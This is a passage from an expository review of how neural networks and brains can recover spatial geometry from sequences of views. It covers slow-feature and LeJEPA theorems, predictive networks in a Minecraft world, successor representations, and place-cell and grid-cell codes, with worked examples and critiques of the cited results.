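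where *K* sets the speed of the random motion and λ is the rate at which the feature changes. Now require φ to be a straight line, φ = *aw* + *b*. Its slope is constant, so the equation reduces to

$$K\,(\log p)' = -\lambda\left(w + \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

Integrating gives a log *p* that is quadratic in *w*, which is a Gaussian and nothing else.

Henning Sprekeler and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for the other distributions, the slowest feature of a single variable still either always rises or always falls as that variable increases. It therefore keeps the places in order, even when it distorts the distances between them.

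Klindt and colleagues summarise their two theorems as an "if and only if", which is slightly too strong, because a Gaussian distribution is necessary but not sufficient. They give an example of a Gaussian world to which the first theorem doesn't apply, where the state jumps to its mirror image before each step whenever it is within one standard deviation of the centre. The jumps leave the distribution unchanged but alter the slowest features.

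All coordinates must also change at similar speeds. If one changes more than twice as fast as another, a quadratic function of the slow coordinate changes more slowly than the fast coordinate. In a test of this case, the encoder learned the quadratic function and left out the fast coordinate.

### How close is close enough

Real networks never reach the optimum exactly. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best value for a linear map, and ε the distance between the covariance matrix of the activations and the identity matrix. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation or reflection *Q* satisfies

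$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(w) - Qw\rVert^2 \;\le\; D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The first term limits how much of the representation is nonlinear, and the second limits how far the linear part is from a rotation.

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = ε = 0.01, *D* is 0.01/0.18 = 0.0556 and the whole bound is 0.0556 + 0.0656² = 0.060. The variance of a position in a plane is 2 in these units, so the error is at most 3% of the variance. The root-mean-square error could still be 0.245 standard deviations, or 245 metres for the walker.

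With the same δ and ε, the bound at ρ = 0.99 is 0.77, which guarantees very little. When successive views are almost identical, linear and quadratic functions both correlate almost perfectly with their next values, so an embedding can bend a lot with only a small excess loss. For a fixed δ, the bound is tightest near ρ = 0.5. The experiments nevertheless gave the best results at much higher values of ρ, presumably because δ shrank as the steps got shorter.

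### What the experiments recovered

An ordinary network trained with LeJEPA almost completely undid the radius-dependent twist, and a linear probe then recovered position with an *R*² of 0.989. Klindt and colleagues also scrambled between 2 and 4,096 hidden variables with a random nonlinear network. A linear probe on the scrambled data explained about three quarters of the variance. After training, a linear probe on the encoder's output explained more than 99.9% for up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables, it explained 66% when training used batches of 256 examples and 99.9% with batches of 1,024. The encoder's architecture was designed to reverse the scrambling, so this experiment tests the objective more than whether an ordinary network could find the solution.

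A simulated robot arm with two joints was a harder test, because the encoder had to learn from images. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process of the theorem, *R*² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. They then used recordings of the arm under a trained control policy. With consecutive frames, the probe could not recover the wrist angle at all (*R*² = −0.03). With frames eight steps apart, it recovered the two angles with *R*² of 0.80 and 0.78, but the angles explained only half the variance of the activations. The recorded motion breaks several assumptions, since the angles are not Gaussian, the joints move at different speeds, and the shoulder can turn past a full circle. The experiment therefore doesn't show which violation made recovery worse. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data with something close to a random walk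 instead of a trained policy.

The theorem also assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as the world, a number a designer usually wouldn't know. When the network had eight activations for the two-dimensional twisted plane, a linear probe still recovered position well (*R*² = 0.976). But position linearly explained only 61% of the variance in the activations, because the network had filled the spare dimensions with nonlinear functions of position. As a result, straight-line distances between whole activation vectors no longer matched distances between the recovered positions.

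### A corridor with walls

Positions in physical space rarely follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, an agent that wanders at random in a walled room visits all parts of the floor about equally often.

Take a corridor from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, with ends that turn the agent back. The density *p* is constant, so the equation for the slowest feature becomes *K*φ″ = −λφ, and the slope of φ must be zero at both ends. The solution is

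$$\varphi(x) = \cos(\pi x)$$

The middle tenth of the corridor, from 0.45 to 0.55, takes up 0.313 on this scale, and the first tenth takes up 0.049, so the middle tenth looks about 6.4 times as long. A linear probe would barely reveal this distortion, because the squared correlation between *x* and cos(π*x*) over the corridor is 96/π⁴, which gives an *R*² of 0.986.

The learner has to spread its representations out to reach a variance of 1. A slope in the middle of the corridor does this with the least alignment loss because it separates one half of the places from the other, while a slope near a wall separates only a few places from the rest. Even so, an undistorted code for the corridor has an alignment loss only 12/π² times as high, or 22% more.

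The converse theorem does not cover the corridor, although the same equation describes it, because the corridor has reflecting walls. An agent 5 centimetres from a wall can't take a random step of 20 centimetres towards it, so the noise depends on the agent's position. The proof also assumes that positions extend over the whole line.

The cosine is the best solution when the learner only has to keep its activations uncorrelated and their variance at 1. LeJEPA requires a fully Gaussian distribution, which distorts the corridor in the opposite direction. Only one map turns a uniform corridor into a Gaussian while keeping the places in order, and it stretches the ends without limit. On that map, the tenth from 0.05 to 0.15 is 2.4 times as long as the middle tenth. Since real training enforces the Gaussian shape only approximately, the outcome probably lies between the two distortions, depending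 on how much weight the designer gives to each part of the loss.

In a rectangular hall more than twice as long as it is wide, the function cos(2π*x*/*L*), where *L* is the length, changes more slowly than any function that depends on the width. With only two activations and the variance constraint, the best solution therefore uses both for the length and leaves out the width.

### Asking for the right shape

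These distortions come from requiring the wrong output distribution. In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues instead require the outputs of a smooth, reversible *h* to have exactly the distribution of the true positions, whatever that is. In the limit of very small steps, the best such map is always an isometry. A map that preserves the distribution can't shrink everything, so if it squeezes in one direction, it must stretch elsewhere. If a small square becomes half as wide and twice as long, the sum of its squared stretch factors rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to ¼ + 4 = 4.25, and the alignment loss rises with it. For the uniformly visited corridor, this leaves only *x* itself and its mirror image.

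But the designer has to know the distribution of positions in advance. If the room is visited uniformly, that distribution is the floor plan, so the designer has already supplied the room's outline and proportions. Training only has to determine where each view belongs.

For some spaces, knowing the general shape is enough to recover the geometry. A viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and a pair of freely turning joints is a point on a torus. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such surfaces, replacing additive noise with random motion along the surface. If the states are spread evenly over a sphere and the representations are required to be as well, every best solution is a rotation or reflection. The Gaussian is therefore unique only among worlds with additive noise.

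The guarantee is a little stronger on a sphere than in the Gaussian world. At ρ = 0.9, a nonlinear function on an ordinary sphere has a correlation of at most 0.9³ = 0.73 with its next value, compared with 0.81 in the Gaussian case. The same excess loss therefore allows only about half as much nonlinearity. The guarantee also holds on a torus, but only if its circles are the same size. Otherwise, motion around the larger circle is slower, and the coordinates do not all change at the same rate.

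Nicollier and colleagues trained encoders on images from three simulated worlds with three target shapes each. The scores are *R*² for a linear probe that predicts the true state from the representation.

| World (coordinates of the state) | Gaussian target, 2 activations | Sphere target, 3 activations | Torus target, 4 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a plane (2) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
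| Viewing direction on a sphere (3) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles on a torus (4) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 in five of ten runs |

The torus target failed in the other five runs, with an average of 0.597. Nicollier and colleagues think these networks got stuck in solutions that represented only one of the two angles. The alignment loss averaged 0.093 in the failed runs and 0.052 in the successful ones, so a researcher could have identified and discarded the failures without knowing the true angles.

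The number of activations explains part of the pattern in the table more simply than mismatched geometry does. A linear probe that reads two activations can explain at most two thirds of the variance of three equally variable coordinates, and at most half the variance of four. With three activations and four coordinates, the limit is three quarters. The scores of 0.669, 0.493 and 0.737 are all very close to these limits. In the sphere world, the true direction also explained 99.7% of the variance in the two activations of the Gaussian target. The network had in effect flattened the sphere onto a disc, giving directions on opposite sides of the disc the same vector. This destroys the topology, but it follows from having only two activations.

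A later experiment gives better evidence that shape matters. The world was a product of two spheres with up to 128 dimensions, and one of the Gaussian targets had as many activations as the state had coordinates. At 128 dimensions, the probe scored 0.795 with this Gaussian target and 0.967 with the target that matched the world's shape. A different penalty for enforcing the Gaussian raised its score to 0.846, so the choice of penalty explains some of the gap but not most of it.

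### Separating position from everything else

All these theorems leave a rotation undetermined. This is harmless if the state is only a position, but the state usually includes other things, such as the lighting or the positions of objects. A rotation of the whole state can mix some of the lighting into every activation. The distance between two vectors then combines differences in position with differences in lighting, so a researcher who wants only the spatial distance must first find the directions that encode position. The distribution of the representations doesn't reveal these directions, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation.

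*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information about which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose moving a cup changes 100 pixels and moving a knife changes 50 others. If one activation stands for the cup and another for the knife, there are 150 links between activations and pixels. If both activations are mixtures of cup and knife, each affects all 150 pixels, and there are 300 links. DSReg takes a trained representation, estimates from nearby examples how each pixel responds to each activation, and searches for the rotation that makes these links as sparse as possible.

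Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest links recovers every variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects never cancel exactly. In practice, their method minimises the total size of the responses, which is easier to compute than the number of links. On encoders trained from simulated images, its score was within 0.001 of that of a rotation fitted to the true values. When two variables affected the same pixels, the method could not tell them apart, but it still recovered the plane they span.

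A camera's position is probably such a case, since moving east and moving north both tend to change the whole image. DSReg might then separate the camera's position from the colour of a lamp but be unable to separate east from north. This would not make a map less accurate, because rotating the two coordinates within their plane leaves every distance the same.

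## Learning a place by predicting the next view

LeJEPA learns from the order of views by keeping successive representations close together. The network in the Minecraft world uses the same order differently, by predicting each image from the ones before it. Order carries spatial information because an agent can't move arbitrarily fast. If it covers at most one square per step, and *d* counts the steps on the shortest route between two places, then

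$$d(s_t,\, s_{t+\Delta t}) \le \Delta t$$

Gornet (2027), in *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping*, calls time an implicit metric because views close together in time come from places close together in space. But views from the same place can be far apart in time, as when the agent walks in a loop and returns to a place it left long ago. To build a map, the learner must assign both visits the same location, and it often has to do this to predict well too.

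### From past views to the next one

Gornet and Thomson split the prediction into three factors. Let *I*₀ to *I*ₖ be the images so far, *x* the agent's position and θ its heading. Then

$$P(I_{k+1} \mid I_0,\dots,I_k) = \int \underbrace{P(\text{path} \mid I_0,\dots,I_k)}_{\text{encode}}\; \underbrace{P(x_{k+1},\theta_{k+1} \mid x_k,\theta_k)}_{\text{move}}\; \underbrace{P(I_{k+1} \mid x_{k+1},\theta_{k+1})}_{\text{decode}}$$

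where the integral runs over every path the agent could have taken and every next position. The first factor gives the probability of each path in light of the images, the second says where the agent is likely to go next, and the third says what it would see there.

Suppose an agent moves through five rooms in a ring, coloured clockwise red, green, red, blue and yellow, with the two red rooms identical. In each room, it turns round with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps going. It has seen yellow, red, green, red. Either it kept going in the green room (probability 0.9) and is now in the red room next to the blue one, or it turned round (0.1) and is back in the red room next to the yellow one. Since it may also turn round in the current room, it will next see blue with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, yellow with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and green with 0.10. From the current red image alone, the best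 forecast would be green with probability 0.50, blue with 0.25 and yellow with 0.25.

Gornet and Thomson conclude that an algorithm carrying out these steps would construct an internal coordinate system. It would, but a network can make the same predictions without these steps. In the ring, it could use a table listing what follows each series of four colours. The integral also stays the same if we relabel all the places arbitrarily, as in the shuffled floor plan. So the equation shows that working out one's position is enough for good prediction, but not that a trained network will do this or will lay the positions out as they lie in the world.

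### The map in the Minecraft world

In Gornet and Thomson's network, a convolutional encoder compresses each image. A self-attention layer, which lets each item in a series draw on the others, then combines the compressed images into a latent vector, and a decoder turns that vector into the predicted image. For comparison, Gornet and Thomson trained an autoencoder, a similar network that compresses a single image and then reproduces it. They trained both networks on 82,630 samples.

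| | Predictive network | Autoencoder | True position plus random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of position errors fall below | 7.3 units | 13.1 units | 7.12 units (noise of 4 units) |
| Information about distance | 0.627 bits | 0.227 bits | 0.911 bits (noise of 2 units) |

The second row is the *mutual information* between latent and physical distance, which measures how much knowing the distance between two latent vectors reduces uncertainty about the distance between the two places. The predictive network's mean position error was 5.04 units. If the agent visited all parts of the 40 by 65 world equally often, always guessing the centre would give a mean error of about 20 units.

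The position errors come from a flexible decoder, so a simpler test is more informative about layout. Gornet and Thomson converted each of 128 latent units to on or off, counting it as on wherever its activation was in its top tenth. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the displacement between two places from the difference between their on-off codes. The mean error was 7.89 units in length and 30.6 degrees in direction, compared with 90 degrees for random guessing. A linear readout of displacement is also a linear readout of position, apart from a constant, so the agent's approximate coordinates can be read linearly from the on-off codes.

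Each unit was active in a compact patch, covering on average 255 of the world's 2,600 square units. The threshold mostly determines the patch's size, because it makes every unit active a tenth of the time, but it doesn't require the active places to lie together. When the researchers moved the trees to random places, the old and new patches still overlapped by 83% (shared area divided by combined area), so the map doesn't depend on particular trees.

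They describe the latent distances as recovering the spatial metric. This is too strong, because the curve they fitted was logarithmic:

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert = \alpha \log \lVert x - x' \rVert + \beta$$

On this curve, going from 1 unit apart to 2 adds as much latent distance as going from 20 to 40, so the map compresses long distances and is far from an isometry. Patch size may explain this. A circular patch of 255 square units is about 18 units across, so two places much farther apart than that share few active latent units, and moving them even farther apart can hardly make their codes more different. A curved code might still preserve distances measured along its surface, as the half circle does for the corridor, but we can't tell from straight-line distances between latent vectors.

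Gornet and Thomson also compared only pairs of moments within 100 time steps of each other on the same path, so latent distance could follow physical distance simply because both follow elapsed time. The latent vectors at two nearby moments draw on many of the same images, so even an untrained network with self-attention might give them similar vectors. An agent walking a direct route is also usually near where it was a moment ago. The autoencoder can't rule out this explanation because it has no access to earlier images. In another control, they decoded position from the encoder's output before self-attention and found errors about as high as the autoencoder's. This shows that the image history matters, but it doesn't rule out the elapsed-time explanation either.

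### Two identical red rooms

Gornet and Thomson's second experiment used the ring of five rooms, a circular corridor. The autoencoder assigned images from one red room to the other, and its mean position error was 5.004 units. The predictive network had a mean error of 0.071 units, with low errors in both red rooms. The correlation between latent distances and the logarithmic fit was 0.827 for the predictive network and 0.288 for the autoencoder.

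They report the same correlation, 0.827, for the forest world, and Gornet repeats both figures. The two fits can't be the same, because the mismatch between fitted and observed distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.250 in the corridor and 0.429 in the forest. Such different worlds are unlikely to give correlations that agree to three decimals, so one figure may be a copying error. The large gap between the two networks in the corridor is better evidence than the exact correlation.

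Gornet and Thomson argue from this experiment, and from a theorem, that prediction is necessary for mapping. The theorem is that if two places *x*₁ and *x*₂ produce the same image, no function of the image can return *x*₁ in one case and *x*₂ in the other. This is true of every method that uses one image at a time, but it only shows that the learner needs something besides the current image. A record of earlier images or a count of steps from a known starting point would be enough. Even the 0.071 is compatible with a latent vector that just retains the colours of the last few rooms, because a flexible decoder could compute the position from those.

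Gornet's thesis asks when a series of views determines the map at all. Suppose that two networks of places generate exactly the same collection of view sequences. He proves that they have the same connections, provided that three conditions hold:

- The agent's paths cover every place and every link.
- No two possible starting places look alike, and no two neighbours of the same place look alike.
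- No two places have the same set of possible future views.

A version for continuous spaces gives a homeomorphism. Neither version says anything about distances.

The last condition fails on an endless flat floor whose appearance repeats every ten steps eastward. Places ten steps apart in that direction lead to identical future views, so a predictor needs only one copy of them, and the simplest sufficient representation is a cylinder. The agent could not detect the difference, because the cylinder and the floor look the same from everywhere. A learned map can therefore have the wrong topology even when every prediction is right.

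The circular corridor breaks the second condition, at least if we treat each room as a single place, because both neighbours of the green room are red. The predictive network still succeeded, because Gornet's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this ring, a slightly longer history, back to the last blue or yellow room, is enough to distinguish the two red rooms.

### Predicting against reproducing

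The comparison with an autoencoder changes both the task and the access to history. Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, changed only the task. Their agent wandered through an arena of 64 by 64 locations with randomly coloured walls. Five sensors measured the colour and distance of the wall ahead, and the network also received each move as a compass direction. They trained 50 recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, to predict the next observation, and another 50 to reproduce the current one.

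The agent's coordinates came to line up with the main directions of variation in the activations of the predictive networks, but not in those of the reproducing networks. Access to history wasn't enough to produce this alignment, because a network whose input already contains the right answer can output that answer without remembering anything. A task that demanded memory without prediction would be a harder test of whether prediction matters. Recanatesi and colleagues also limit their claim to linear measures of how well the networks encode position.

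Their other experiment shows more clearly where the geometry comes from. The world is a grid of 25 squares, and each square shows its own random set of five cards, so neighbouring squares look no more alike than distant ones. The network receives the current cards and a move (north, south, east, west or stay) and predicts the next cards. After training, its hidden activations formed a grid when plotted along their two main directions, even though the network could have memorised all 125 combinations of square and move.

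Each square *s* and each move *a* contributes a learned vector to the hidden layer:

$$h = \tanh(w_s + w_a + b)$$

Let *s*′ be the square north of *s*. Going north from *s* and staying at *s*′ both lead to the same cards. In principle the hidden activations could differ and the output layer could merge them, but in training the network made them equal. Then

$$w_s + w_{\text{north}} = w_{s'} + w_{\text{stay}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{s'} - w_s = w_{\text{north}} - w_{\text{stay}}$$

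The right-hand side is the same for every square, so a step north adds the same vector everywhere. This is the same metric invariant as for the camera arm, so the squares form an affine grid before the tanh function bends it.

When Recanatesi and colleagues withheld the moves, the hidden layer still partly reflected the grid but distorted it. The cards themselves contain no geometry, so the network must have learned this partial structure from the order in which the cards appeared.

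In *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024) also train a network to predict the next observation, and they use the relations it learns between actions and observations for planning. They report that the network's "quasi-Euclidean" sense of direction lets it plan almost as well as the best offline algorithms.

### Round the wall or straight through it

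Two squares on either side of a wall are close in a straight line and far apart on foot. Which of these distances does a predictive learner acquire? The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gives an exact answer for one kind of learner. Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017) that place cells encode it. It describes each place by how often the agent can expect to visit every other place from there, counting a visit *t* steps ahead as γᵗ, with γ below 1. If *T* contains the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, then

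$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

Consider a room two squares wide and three squares long. A wall separates the left and right columns in the bottom and middle rows and leaves a gap in the top row. At each step the agent picks one of four directions at random, and it stays put if something is in the way. With γ = 0.9, these are its expected visits from the bottom-left square, with and without the wall:

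| Destination | Straight-line distance | Steps with the wall | Visits without the wall | Visits with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle left | 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 2.50 |
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Top right | 2.24 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Middle right | 1.41 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 5 | 1.85 | 0.28 |

With the wall in place, expected visits fall steadily as the number of steps increases, regardless of straight-line distance. If we use the rows of *M* as representation vectors, the vector for the bottom-left square is 2.65 from that of the square above it and 7.12 from that of the square just across the wall. Without the wall, these distances are 2.13 and 2.02. The wall therefore pushes the vectors for the two bottom squares apart. Distances between vectors follow the order of travel distances, but on a compressed scale. The walk between the two bottom squares is five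 times as long as a single step, while their vectors are only 2.7 times as far apart as those of the bottom-left square and the one above it.

The eigenvectors of *M* show the same effect. An eigenvector of *T* is a pattern of values over the squares that one step of the random walk merely shrinks, by a factor λ, and *M* has the same eigenvectors:

$$Tv = \lambda v \quad\Rightarrow\quad Mv = \frac{v}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

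Patterns that change slowly from step to step have λ near 1, so they dominate *M*. Without the wall, the slowest pattern other than the constant one is 0.87 in the bottom row, 0 in the middle and −0.87 at the top, the same in both columns, so it encodes position along the room's length. With the wall, the slowest pattern runs 0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71, −0.97 along the route from bottom left to bottom right. These values are samples of the corridor cosine, because the wall has turned the room into a bent corridor. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggested that grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places, encode such eigenvectors.

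A learner that receives its own moves as input can recover straight-line distance instead of walking distance. As in the card game, each move adds a fixed vector. To get around the wall, the agent moves up, up, right, down, down. The ups and downs cancel, so the square across the wall ends up one step to the right. This works only if the agent never tries to walk into the wall. When it does, "right" leaves it in place, and no single vector can represent both a blocked and an unblocked move to the right.

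Travel distance suits known routes, but straight-line distance becomes useful if someone opens a door in the wall, because an agent that knows the two squares are adjacent can expect a shortcut. People seem to use both kinds of relation. In *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization* (2023), participants explored freely to learn where stimuli were, then chose between stimuli for reward. The researchers modelled how each participant extended known rewards to other stimuli, using one similarity measure that decayed with straight-line distance and another based on which stimuli had predicted which, and found that both relations guided the choices.

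The Minecraft world would be a good place to distinguish straight-line distance from walking distance, because a river with a single bridge runs through it. Gornet and Thomson pooled all their pairs of positions and compared distances in latent space only with straight-line distance. Their network was not given the agent's moves, so one would expect the two banks to lie farther apart in its latent space than in the world.

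### Maps shaped by habit

The matrix *T* depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the floor plan. Suppose the small room has no wall, but the agent habitually crosses between the columns only in the top row and stays put whenever it would otherwise cross lower down. Its transitions are then the same as in the walled room, so its successor representation is the same too.

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) systematically varies an agent's behaviour while keeping the network and the world the same. The world is a maze modelled on a real labyrinth for mice, a tree of 127 junctions and dead ends in which every junction splits in two. The network receives the agent's current point and a move (left, right or back), and predicts the next point and the probability of a reward there. The agent normally explores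 by choosing the moves that should teach it most. At each exploratory step it switches with probability *p* to heading for the reward it expects, and after finding the reward it must explore for at least seven steps.

Agents with low *p* learned the maze's connections faster and more accurately, but agents with *p* between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached the reward fastest. Agents with much higher values often failed to identify the rewarded point because they kept following a faulty map of rewards that they had too little experience to correct.

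Shilova and colleagues also measured the geometry of the 16-number latent vectors, averaging over 30 runs. They checked whether the vectors along a one-way walk were in order of depth in the maze, whether inward and outward moves occupied separate regions, and how much longer the latent path was than the straight line between its ends. Exploratory agents did better on all three measures.

This is good evidence that habits change the representation, but the three measures can't establish that the representation resembles the maze. A code that contained only depth and direction of travel, and gave all 64 dead ends the same vector on arrival, would score perfectly on every measure despite losing all the branching. The second measure even gives a higher score when one place has different vectors depending on the agent's direction. Those differences may well help prediction, but they mean the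 latent vector is not a function of place alone.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of the network on the recorded path of each of several thirsty mice in the real labyrinth. Paths that covered the maze more evenly produced better scores on the same measures. This is only a correlation, because nobody controlled how the mice explored. The study also did not compare the networks' representations with recordings from the mice's brains, so its findings about representations apply only to the networks.

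### Adding a sense of motion

If order alone favours travel distance, a record of the agent's speed and direction should help with the rest. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation*, using a network much like Gornet and Thomson's. They added a second output, which had to match a position code from a separate motion module that adds up velocities (*path integration*). They used three Minecraft worlds: one with two identical, partly overlapping rooms; an indoor world with changing light and a moving minecart; and Gornet and Thomson's forest, cave and river.

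| Change relative to no motion information | Identical rooms | Changing indoor scene | Forest, cave and river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nearest neighbours, above chance | +6.9% | +32.3% | +31.5% |
| Position error | −14.1% | −5.1% | −16.0% |
| Next-image error | −41.8% | −14.0% | −14.7% |
| Next-image error, with plain velocity instead of the module | −43.0% | −14.4% | −12.7% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, yet plain velocity improved the neighbourhoods less and did not reliably reduce position error, which rose in some worlds. Two networks can therefore predict the next view about equally well and have maps of different quality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good prediction alone produces a good map.

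Yu and colleagues call self-motion a structural prior and distinguish it from explicit supervision. However, they had already trained the motion module to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells at known positions in a simulated arena, so the module brought true coordinates into the system, along with the straight-line geometry that relates them. Its output was local, because it started each series of ten images at the same origin and gave only the displacement since the series began. The network still had to use the images to work out how the different series fit together.

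The networks were also tested on a four-legged robot that had to identify the nearest of four landmarks from its camera view and walk to it. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with the motion prior and four of ten without it. If the prior had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. In every failure, the robot mistook the second-nearest landmark for the nearest.

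## Reading a map from the code alone: place cells and grid cells

To fit a probe or compute a Procrustes error, a researcher has to know where the agent really was. The rest of an animal's brain receives signals from cells in the hippocampus, but it has no record of the animal's true coordinates and no list showing which cell goes with which part of the room.

Whatever such a reader recovers has to come from the activity itself and from the reader's assumptions about how the code works.

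### Holes from cells that fire together

A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular region, called the cell's *place field*. In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) asked what someone could learn about a room from the firing of place cells without knowing any of their fields. If several cells fire within the same quarter of a second, the animal is probably somewhere their fields overlap. They call such a set a *cell group*, and count a cell as a member only if it fires at six or more times its average rate.

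The reader then builds a *simplicial complex*, a shape made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Each cell becomes a point, each group of two an edge, and each group of three a filled triangle. The *nerve theorem* guarantees that this complex has the same holes as the environment if the fields cover every accessible place and are all *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a field stays inside it.

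Here are two recordings from five cells. A group of three also counts as three groups of two.

| Recording | Largest cell groups | Points | Edges | Triangles | Points − edges + triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 5-1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1-2-3, 1-3-4, 1-4-5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

In these small complexes, the last column equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. Both are in one piece, so A has one hole and B has none. The fields in A must form a ring, perhaps around a pillar, though the reader can't tell how wide the pillar is. In B, field 1 could be a long oval with the other four in a row across it.

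Without convexity, the answer can be wrong. A straight corridor also produces recording A if cell 1 has a second field at the far end, and the reader would then mistake the corridor for a loop. According to Curto and Itskov, 5–10% of place cells have two fields in a box a metre wide. The reader can correct this error if at least two fields cover every spot, because the groups that contain cell 1 then form two unconnected clusters and cell 1 can be treated as two cells.

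Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats in five square environments with zero to four holes. In each of 300 trials, they covered every environment with 70 randomly placed fields. A trial counted as correct only if the numbers of pieces, holes and higher-dimensional cavities were all right. Accuracy was close to 100% at low noise and stayed very high when they moved 5% of each cell's spikes to random times. When they moved 10%, more than half of the trials were still correct. This is quite impressive, because one false group can make the count wrong. For example, adding the group 1-3 to recording A gives 5 − 6 = −1, which means two holes.

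In every trial, pooling cells from different environments produced higher-dimensional cavities, which a flat floor cannot have. A reader could therefore tell that the activity did not come from a single room.

False groups also accumulate over time. In *The importance of forgetting*, Chowdhury, Dai and Mémoli (2018) simulated ten-minute explorations with stray firing, and they discarded groups that had not fired together recently. They were best at distinguishing arenas with different numbers of obstacles when they kept only groups from about the last four minutes.

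### Distances from overlaps

To get distances, Curto and Itskov treat each cell group as a small location, the region where exactly those fields overlap. Two groups are neighbours if they differ by one cell, as happens when the animal crosses the edge of one field. The reader links all neighbours and measures the distance between two groups along the shortest path:

$$d(C, C') = \min_{\text{paths}} \sum_{\text{links}} \mu_k$$

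Here *k* is the number of cells that two neighbouring groups share, and μₖ is the length of the link between them. Groups that share many cells have short links between them, because many overlapping fields cut the floor into small regions.

With 90 cells, the average error in distance was 0.036 times the side length of the box, or about 7% of the average distance between two random points in the box. The comparison allowed only one overall change of scale, so the reader had recovered the room approximately up to a similarity. Curto and Itskov also laid the groups out on a plane and placed points with an average error of about 3%. That result is weaker evidence about distances because they first used a general affine map to align the layout, which would hide any stretching.

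Overlaps alone don't give distances. The link lengths μₖ come from simulations in which Curto and Itskov scattered round fields of equal size over a box and averaged the distances between neighbouring regions. They suggest that the brain could have these lengths built in. The size of the place fields therefore sets the scale for distance, much as the random step does in the theorem about LeJEPA.

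Suppose someone made the room three times as long from east to west, and every place field stretched with it. The same cells would fire together, and the reader would draw the same square map as before. Dabaghian and colleagues cite experiments in which place fields stretched along with the environment while the relative timing of spikes stayed largely the same. They argue from this that a map based on which cells fire together is topological, though they leave open whether the hippocampus encodes distances in some other way.

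Curto and Itskov rule out such stretching by assuming that fields are roughly round and similar in size. They also assume that:

- fields stay where they are and do not depend on the animal's direction
- cells fire little outside their fields
- obstacles are larger than the fields

Their reconstruction worked despite some variation in field size, but got rapidly worse once the standard deviation of the radii passed 5% of the side of the box. Where fields are dense, a path crosses more edges, so the reconstruction overestimates distances. If animals judge distance from cell groups alone, they should make the same mistake, which would be a way to test the theory.

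### Why a grid module forms a torus

*Grid cells*, in the medial entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, each fire at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They therefore lack the single firing field that the nerve theorem needs. As Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, grid cells come in *modules*, of which a rodent has only a handful. Within a module, all cells have the same lattice, but each cell's is shifted by a different amount.

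In a corridor, suppose a module has a spacing of 30 centimetres. Its activity is then the same at 10, 40 and 70 centimetres, so an animal that walks straight ahead takes the module's activity round a circle again and again. On a floor, the lattice repeats along two directions, **e**₁ and **e**₂:

$$h(x + m\,\mathbf{e}_1 + n\,\mathbf{e}_2) = h(x) \quad \text{for all whole numbers } m, n$$

Every activity pattern the module can produce therefore occurs within one diamond-shaped tile. Its opposite edges are joined, as in Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's grid world, so the module's activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus has Betti numbers *b*₀ = 1, *b*₁ = 2 and *b*₂ = 1, whereas an empty room has 1, 0 and 0.

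The topology of the code is therefore different from the topology of the room. In a room larger than one tile, a single module isn't even enough to decode position. Curto and Itskov's method would find the holes of the torus from the cell groups, because each grid cell has many fields in the room but only one on the torus (Hermansen, 2021, *Space wrapped onto a grid cell torus*). Someone reading only this module could not tell whether the world was a flat floor or a torus.

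The repetition makes it easy to keep track of position by adding up movements (path integration). A step of 25 centimetres from phase 10 leads to phase 5, since 10 + 25 − 30 = 5, whether the animal starts at 10, 40 or 70 centimetres. Dorrell and Whittington compare this code with two alternatives. Cells with one field each are just as easy to update, but the number of cells limits how many places they can distinguish. Cells with several irregular fields can distinguish far more places, but the brain would need a separate updating rule for every combination of active cells.

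Other modules resolve the ambiguity. Suppose a second module has a spacing of 40 centimetres, and the phase is 10 in the first module and 30 in the second. The first phase is consistent with positions 10, 40, 70 and 100, and the second with 30, 70 and 110, so within the first 120 centimetres the animal must be at 70. If it now walks 20 centimetres, each module updates its own phase, the first to 0 and the second to 10, and the only position in that range consistent with both is 90.

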